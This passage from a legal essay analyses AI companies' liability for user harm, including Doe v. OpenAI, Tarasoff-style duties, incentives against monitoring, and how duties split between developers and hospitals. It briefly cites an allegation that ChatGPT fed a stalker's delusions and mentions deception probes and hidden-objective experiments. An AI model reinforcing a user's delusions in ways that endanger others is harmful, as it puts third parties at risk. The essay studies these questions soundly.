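The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* had warned the company herself. She is suing anonymously over a former boyfriend who, she says, used ChatGPT to stalk her. Her lawyers give these dates in Edelson PC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026):

- **28 August 2025.** OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day.
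- **29 August.** OpenAI told him that it had made a mistake and restored the account.
- **13 November.** Doe reported him to OpenAI by name. She explained that he was using ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and business contacts.
- **14 November.** OpenAI's support staff called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing more.
- **January 2026.** After he had threatened her repeatedly, police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

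A court found the man unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April another order cleared the way for his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. Doe sued in San Francisco Superior Court the next day. She asked for an emergency order to keep him off ChatGPT and make OpenAI check that he had no new accounts (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn told OpenAI to keep the account suspended until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). No later ruling appears to have been published.

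In its public response, part of which appears in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it had worked with clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds in sensitive moments. That doesn't explain why it restored the account. No court has tested Doe's allegations. She has not seen the man's chats and relies on documents he sent her and emails he copied her on.

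Her lawyers plead that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the weapons flag and her report. They also plead constructive knowledge, saying that a proper review in November would have found conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion".

The August decision may be easier to defend than it looks. The man was writing obsessively about breathing and suffocation, and a reviewer could have concluded in good faith that an automated weapons flag was a false alarm. Doe's lawyers argue that the later arrest proved the ban right, but that argument relies on hindsight. The November facts are much worse for OpenAI. A named victim had described the abuse in detail, the account was already flagged, and the company needed only to review it. The claim therefore rests on a duty to use what OpenAI already had, not to acquire or develop anything new.

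One of Doe's claims is for negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person when one knows, or should know, that the person is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. OpenAI could not answer this claim by arguing that it isn't a psychotherapist, but it could still argue that providing a chatbot account is not much like lending a car.

### The therapist's duty to protect

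OpenAI's comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. A patient told his psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the patient killed her about two months later.

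The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person if the therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person, or should have determined this by the standards of the profession. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

Justice Mosk agreed that the psychologist should have given a warning, because the psychologist had predicted the violence. But Mosk objected to holding therapists liable for violence they should have predicted but didn't, because he doubted that psychiatrists had any reliable standard for predicting it. California's legislature later moved toward his view with a 1985 statute, which makes therapists liable for failing to warn or protect only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

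Mosk's objection is stronger for AI companies. Therapists meet their patients and can ask them questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have only a few pages of text from someone who could be writing a novel. If courts do extend *Tarasoff* to chatbots, it would make sense to start with cases in which staff had actually concluded that a user was dangerous. British Columbia alleges that staff reached that conclusion.

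The requirement of an identifiable victim favours Doe, who was named in the reports and had written to the company. Accounts of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats describe scenarios of gun violence, not a threat against a particular person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The province can reply that it is asking for a call to the police, who don't need a victim's name to visit the person making threats. Doe already knew she was in danger, so a warning would have told her little, and she needed OpenAI to act on the account instead.

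### What a duty to report would cost

Dangerous users are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag people who are not dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. A classifier that flags 90 of those 100, and one in a thousand of the other users, will produce about 50,000 false alarms. If the company reported every flag, police would receive more than 500 mistaken reports for each correct one. Human reviewers might cut the list to 300 people, 60 of them dangerous. One report in five would then be right, but 240 innocent people would still be reported to the police, and 40 of the 100 people planning violence would not be.

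Reporting also means staff read private conversations and pass them to the state. Judge Corley gave OpenAI's privacy arguments little weight, but she was deciding whether to seal court papers about a dead woman's chats, many of which the press had already published. A living user who has committed no crime has a much stronger interest in privacy.

Some people may also stop asking for help. Justice Clark predicted in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hold things back, and that more violence could result. The economist Griffin Edwards found some support for this in a 2014 comparison of American states, estimating that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. That is one study, and states that adopt such laws may differ in other ways, but it's a good reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer.

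OpenAI reports that after a series of more cautious answers, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she would use another AI tool. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Moving to a less careful service doesn't make a user less dangerous, and the company that noticed her can no longer see what she is doing.

Cutting off an account is less intrusive than calling the police, but it has drawbacks too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether a court could also order Google to close someone's Gmail account, and points out that the man in Doe's case was not a party, so he couldn't defend his own right to free speech.

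These drawbacks are a strong argument against a duty to report every flag, but a much weaker one against a duty to have a competent person review serious flags, to look again when a victim writes in, and to call the police when staff believe violence is likely. A company can do all this and still miss someone dangerous, and a court could then find that it had taken reasonable care.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

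The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a case largely because OpenAI's system flagged a user whom its staff then discussed reporting. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would struggle to say this so plainly about the Tumbler Ridge user.

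An oversight tool can reduce harm and still raise a firm's liability costs. Suppose a company expects ten serious incidents a year, each causing $10 million of harm. Without a scanner, victims can seldom show that the company should have known of the danger, so they win one case in ten and the company expects to pay $10 million a year. A scanner would prevent five of the incidents. In the other five, staff would see an alert and misjudge it, and victims could use the record of that alert to win four cases in five. The company would then expect to pay $40 million a year, four times as much as before, even though the scanner had halved the harm.

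Rane calls it a paradox that the people who could foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to try. A similar worry is that armies would avoid precise weapons to escape a duty to use them. But armies want precision anyway, while a company gains less from discovering that its product has hurt people.

The proposal in Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) would give such records more weight in court. Courts would use an AI system's behaviour to assess the human choices behind it, treating what the system predicts as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A warning in a safety log would then help prove that the harm was foreseeable, and a system that logged warnings without passing them to anyone would look badly designed. In practice, a firm that kept a safety log would have a duty to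 act on it. That seems right for those firms, but it would make Rane's problem worse unless courts were at least as hard on firms that kept no logs.

Rane's claim is probably too strong for the largest developers. OpenAI built its classifiers and reviewed accounts without a clear legal duty to do so, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid violent users and bad publicity. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 lawsuits over harm involving chatbot users had been filed against AI companies even before a new group of Tumbler Ridge cases in September, so ignorance hasn't protected the industry from being sued. The incentive to stay ignorant may do more damage after a firm has started looking, when it can keep logs for a week instead of a year, ask staff not to put their worries in writing, or leave a troubling result without a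 follow-up test.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Courts can already punish deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as knowledge, under a test that requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. An AI company that cancelled a test because its engineers expected a bad result could meet that description. The rule matters most for claims that require actual knowledge, such as the accusation that OpenAI aided and abetted the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But it doesn't cover a firm that never suspected anything because it never spent money on looking.

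Constructive knowledge does apply to that firm. In the example of the ten incidents, suppose courts decided that a careful company would have had a scanner, and victims of a company without one won nine cases in ten. That company would expect to pay $90 million, and the scanner would save it $50 million. The incentive problem largely disappears once the law requires the tool, so it is most serious for new tools that no court yet expects anyone to use, which include most interpretability methods.

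Improving safeguards after an accident can also look like an admission that the old ones were inadequate. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this worry by barring plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in federal court, it couldn't prove its case by pointing out that OpenAI now runs reasoning monitors on its hacking tests. It could use that evidence if OpenAI claimed that such monitoring had been impossible.

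The rule removes a reason not to fix flaws, but it does little to reassure a firm deciding whether to look for them. It covers only measures taken after the injury. If a developer finds a flaw in January and fixes it in a new version in February, and a user of the old version is injured in March and sues, the rule does not protect the developer. Most federal courts also apply the rule only to the repair, not to the investigation that led to it. The rule therefore probably would not exclude OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack or Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge.

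Mandatory testing addresses the problem more directly, because a firm can't save money by staying ignorant if the law requires it to look. Rane wants regulators to require tests and simulations before the public uses a system, and to make developers disclose the results. Rane would also have courts and regulators adopt presumptions against AI developers, who could rebut them by publishing their analyses, releasing data that others can check, and letting independent testers try the full range of real uses. Independent testers are important because a developer that chooses its own required test may pick one it expects to pass.

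But no test before release would have identified Van Rootselaar or Doe's stalker. Finding them required monitoring actual conversations, and a law requiring every company to do this would reduce privacy for all users. A duty to test also doesn't determine what a firm must do about a bad result, unless the law also requires a response.

The last remedy is to protect firms that disclose problems in good faith. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was criminal or caused an accident. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from fining a developer over a failure that it had reported quickly and was correcting. Unlike Ball's certificates, this rule need not take away anyone's right to sue.

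Developers would want more than that, since they may fear lawsuits more than fines. A legislature could bar the reports themselves as evidence, while letting injured people prove the same facts from other records. This would work fairly well for evaluations and near misses, where the public benefits from hearing about a flaw early and nobody has yet been hurt. It would be a mistake to extend this protection to alerts about particular users. Doe has never seen the chats that she says put her in danger, and if the law also hid OpenAI's flag and its decision to restore the account, she would have little left to prove what the company knew.

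## How the duty differs between developers and deployers

A warning helps only if somebody can see it and act on it, and the firms that build and use AI differ a good deal in both respects. Compare a leading laboratory that trains a model, a hospital that buys access to it over the internet, and a five-person firm that has downloaded a different model and runs it on its own computers. Typically they can do the following:

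| | Laboratory | Hospital buying access | Small firm with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Yes, before release and with safeguards off | Only from outside, on its own cases | Yes, even with any filters removed |
| Read logs and reasoning | Yes, though contracts and privacy law may protect customers' records | Its own records, plus whatever the vendor provides | Yes, if it sets up logging |
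| Inspect the internals | Yes, and the training data too | No | Yes, but rarely the training data |
| Change the model | Yes | Only settings and instructions | Yes, with enough skill |
| Switch it off | For every customer at once | Only in its own wards | Only its own copy |

The small firm can in principle do almost as much as the laboratory and far more than the hospital, but it probably employs nobody who has built a probe, and it lacks the training data that mattered so much in the experiment on finding a hidden objective. If the laboratory discovers a flaw, it can correct the hospital's model overnight, while the developer of the downloaded model can only publish a corrected version and hope that the firm installs it.

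A tool may therefore create a duty for all three or for only one of them. All three can log what an agent does and have someone read the worrying parts, but only the laboratory can realistically run a deception probe.

### Capacity and the standard of care

Being small or inexperienced doesn't lower the five-person firm's standard of care in negligence law, but special knowledge can raise the laboratory's. Courts compare professionals with others in the same field. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes the traditional malpractice test as what a reasonable member of the same specialty would have done in that situation, so a family doctor doesn't have to read a scan as well as a radiologist. It would be natural to treat organisations the same way, and expect the hospital to have the skills of a competent hospital that uses AI and the laboratory to have those of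 a competent laboratory.

International law makes more allowance for limited means. Many of its rules require due diligence, or reasonable efforts to prevent harm, and what is reasonable depends partly on a state's capacity. Coco and Dias (2024) apply these rules to AI in *‘Handle with Care’*. They explain that a state doesn't have to do the impossible, but must acquire the minimum government machinery it needs to meet its obligations. Under the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, a lack of resources doesn't exempt a state from acquiring all reasonable means of complying.

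This duty would cost states much less than a duty to buy guided bombs, which most lawyers reject, because the measures that Coco and Dias propose are mostly procedures, such as impact assessments, testing and operator training. They also think a state can be responsible for failures it should have foreseen. AI is known to fail on cases unlike its training data, so a state that lets companies use facial recognition on an ethnic group missing from that data should expect mistakes.

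These obligations bind states, so they are only a model for hospitals. Still, it seems sensible to combine a fixed minimum with further duties that grow with an organisation's means. As with unequal armies, the same rule would apply to everyone, but the steps it required would differ. Every hospital that used AI on patients would need somebody able to switch it off, while only a large one would need its own team of testers.

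### Should small deployers owe less?

The usual argument for leniency toward small deployers is that they lack money and staff. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, report that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. A hospital that small is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances, because it may not be able to audit the product independently. Among hospitals using AI, 61% had checked its accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked it for bias. Palmieri and colleagues think courts may take limited resources into account.

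Small hospitals also have a statistical problem that money wouldn't solve. Imagine a 60-bed hospital that uses a program to look for tumours on chest scans, and has 20 patients a year with lung cancer. The vendor says the program misses 5% of cancers, which would be one a year, but at this hospital the true figure is 10%. The hospital would still see no more than one miss in about two years out of five, so even if it was careful, it could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

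However, a missed tumour is just as bad for a patient in a small hospital as in a large one. A lower standard would also encourage vendors to sell their least proven products to the buyers least able to notice a problem. A hospital that can't oversee a program can usually do without it.

These objections seem stronger, especially since a deployer that puts fewer people at risk already owes less care under the Hand formula. But small hospitals need a cheaper way to meet the standard. If 40 of them pooled their results, they would have about 80 misses among 800 cancers a year instead of the 40 expected from the vendor's figure, a gap that would be hard to overlook. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals rely on state licences instead of examining every doctor themselves, but that no agency plays this role for AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes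 industry, has proposed a network of private laboratories to do it. The Trump administration opposes this, and critics worry that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors.

Some shared work has begun anyway. The nonprofit ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In May 2026, CHAI published playbooks whose minimum controls vary with an organisation's size, according to *AI Governance in Health Care* by the law firm Baker Donelson. The Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, launched a certificate soon afterwards. Its leaders said the certificate should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, 2026).

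Baker Donelson expects organisations without a comparable framework to face closer scrutiny as these norms spread. A small hospital could then find it harder to argue that it lacked the resources, because there would be a written list of what hospitals of its size can manage. But the certificate covers an organisation's practices, not individual products, so it wouldn't show that the tumour program works.

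### A proposal to divide the duties

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the digest of Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, proposes one duty for deployers, another for developers and a third for both. Htin's main worry is that the law will put a person in charge of a system nobody can supervise and then blame that person. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

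Under the proposal, deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do. A doctor might have to record an opinion before seeing the program's result, which makes it harder to just agree with the program. Staff would practise on cases where the program fails. The display would show when a case was unlike the training data and which parts of the image the program relied on most.

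Developers would have to show that their product was robust. If it caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard, such as the NIST framework. Developers and deployers would both monitor the product after its release. Developers would fix known flaws, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Other developers could then no longer call those failures unforeseeable.

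Htin justifies the developer's share with the principle of the cheapest cost avoider, which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If a warning for unusual cases cost the developer $3 million to build, and each of 1,000 hospitals would otherwise spend $30,000 on extra checks, building the warning would save $27 million overall. But the same principle sometimes places liability on the hospital. If a new scanner produces darker images that make the program less accurate, the hospital knows about the scanner and the developer doesn't.

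The proposal is weaker on two points. It would let developers rebut the presumption with paperwork, although Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive. It also assumes that it is almost impossible for a hospital to check a program that finds tumours no doctor can see. A doctor may be unable to verify a single result, but the hospital can compare a year of results with later biopsies.

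The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, also wants to divide responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. The AMA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for a doctor who has no say in which program the hospital buys. It is less convincing for a doctor who ignores a plainly wrong result.

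### What the hospital must do itself

The 60-bed hospital has to watch whatever only it can see. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary guidance from 2025, advises hospitals to check tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients. For the tumour program, that would mean at least:

- comparing its results with later diagnoses, and looking separately at groups such as older patients, since a program developed on younger, healthier people may do worse with them
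- checking whether the radiologists still examine the scans or simply accept the program's marks
- testing it again after the vendor updates it or the hospital changes its scanners
- deciding who can switch it off, and how the department will work without it.

The hospital can't examine the model's internals or training data, or repeat the developer's security tests, so it may reasonably rely on the vendor for these, but it needs information from the vendor to rely on. The guidance tells hospitals to ask how the vendor tested the product, how it looked for bias, and whether it will check the product on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. A sales brochure that promises "clinical-grade accuracy" doesn't provide this information.

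If the vendor has no test results for comparable patients and won't run a test, the hospital should normally refuse to use the program for diagnosis. It should be equally reluctant if it can't get a log of which version produced which result. If the vendor updates the program in May and the radiologists notice several missed tumours in June, nobody can tell without the log whether the update was responsible or which other patients need a second look. The hospital could solve part of this problem by saving every scan and result itself, if the vendor announces its updates.

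Refusal isn't always right. A program that drafts appointment letters needs much less evidence. A hospital with one overworked radiologist may also have good reason to use an imperfect tumour program, if the radiologist reads each scan first and then consults the program. A patient whose tumour the program misses is then no worse off, as long as the radiologist doesn't start reading less carefully.

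### When a developer sells or publishes a tool

A developer can also change its customers' duties by deciding who gets a tool. Suppose the laboratory builds a probe that scores how likely its model is to be guessing. While the laboratory keeps the probe to itself, only the laboratory can have a duty to use it. If it shows the score beside every answer at no extra charge, a doctor at the hospital who ignores high scores may be careless. If the laboratory charges $5,000 a year for the score, the hospital may have a duty to buy it, depending on how much harm it would prevent there.

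Publishing the probe's code might let the five-person firm adapt it to its downloaded model, though this could take skills the firm doesn't have. The hospital would gain nothing, because it can't access the activations that the probe reads.

The laboratory's own duty wouldn't end when it sold the tool. It knows how often the score is wrong and has to tell its customers. It can also switch the score on for everybody with one change, so it would find it harder than any single hospital would to justify leaving an inexpensive safeguard off by default. It also couldn't pass on responsibility by releasing a tool that only specialists can interpret, since a 60-bed hospital can't realistically use one.

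Vendors already offer some help of this kind. Joint Commission and CHAI mention monitoring dashboards from AI vendors and monitoring functions inside electronic record systems. But they don't report how many vendors provide these tools or how many failures the tools catch, so their guidance is better evidence that such tools exist than that a typical hospital can get a good one. Doctors evidently want more from vendors. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

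### What contracts can shift

If the tumour program fails, the patient can sue the hospital, the vendor or both. A contract between the hospital and the vendor doesn't take away the patient's claim, but mostly decides which of them pays in the end. Suppose a court orders the vendor to pay $2 million, and the hospital has agreed to indemnify (reimburse) the vendor. The patient still collects from the vendor, which then claims the money from the hospital. If the hospital is bankrupt, the vendor bears the loss.

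A contract can also assign monitoring. If the vendor promises to check every month whether the program's accuracy has fallen, the hospital can more reasonably leave that check to the vendor. If three months pass without a report, the hospital can no longer do so. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, and a contract between them can't cancel those duties.

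Vendors' usual contract terms make it harder for deployers to defend relying on them. Most AI vendors disclaim any warranty that their products' output is accurate, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*. A hospital that signed such a disclaimer would struggle to argue in court that it had simply trusted the vendor on accuracy. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* adds that vendors often try to limit their indemnities in ways that ordinary software contracts don't. The AMA's October 2026 framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

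NSO considers this a buyer's market and advises customers to bargain for monitoring support, indemnities and proof that the developer has enough insurance. A large hospital chain can probably get these, but a rural hospital may have to accept the standard form. Privacy terms can also make monitoring harder. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) suggests restricting a vendor's use of prompts, outputs and usage data to benchmark or improve its models. This protects patients' privacy, but a complete ban may stop the vendor from noticing that the program has become less accurate. An exception for safety monitoring would avoid most of the problem.

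Patients may find it hard to tell which company was at fault. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted in Medical Brief, warns that the parties may blame one another and may already have reallocated liability by contract. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, explains that American plaintiffs don't have to identify the responsible company at the start. They can sue everyone involved and use the court's disclosure process to find out who controlled the risk. A hospital that had kept no record of the program's versions and results would then have trouble proving that the vendor was to blame, even if the vendor had agreed by contract to pay for its own mistakes.
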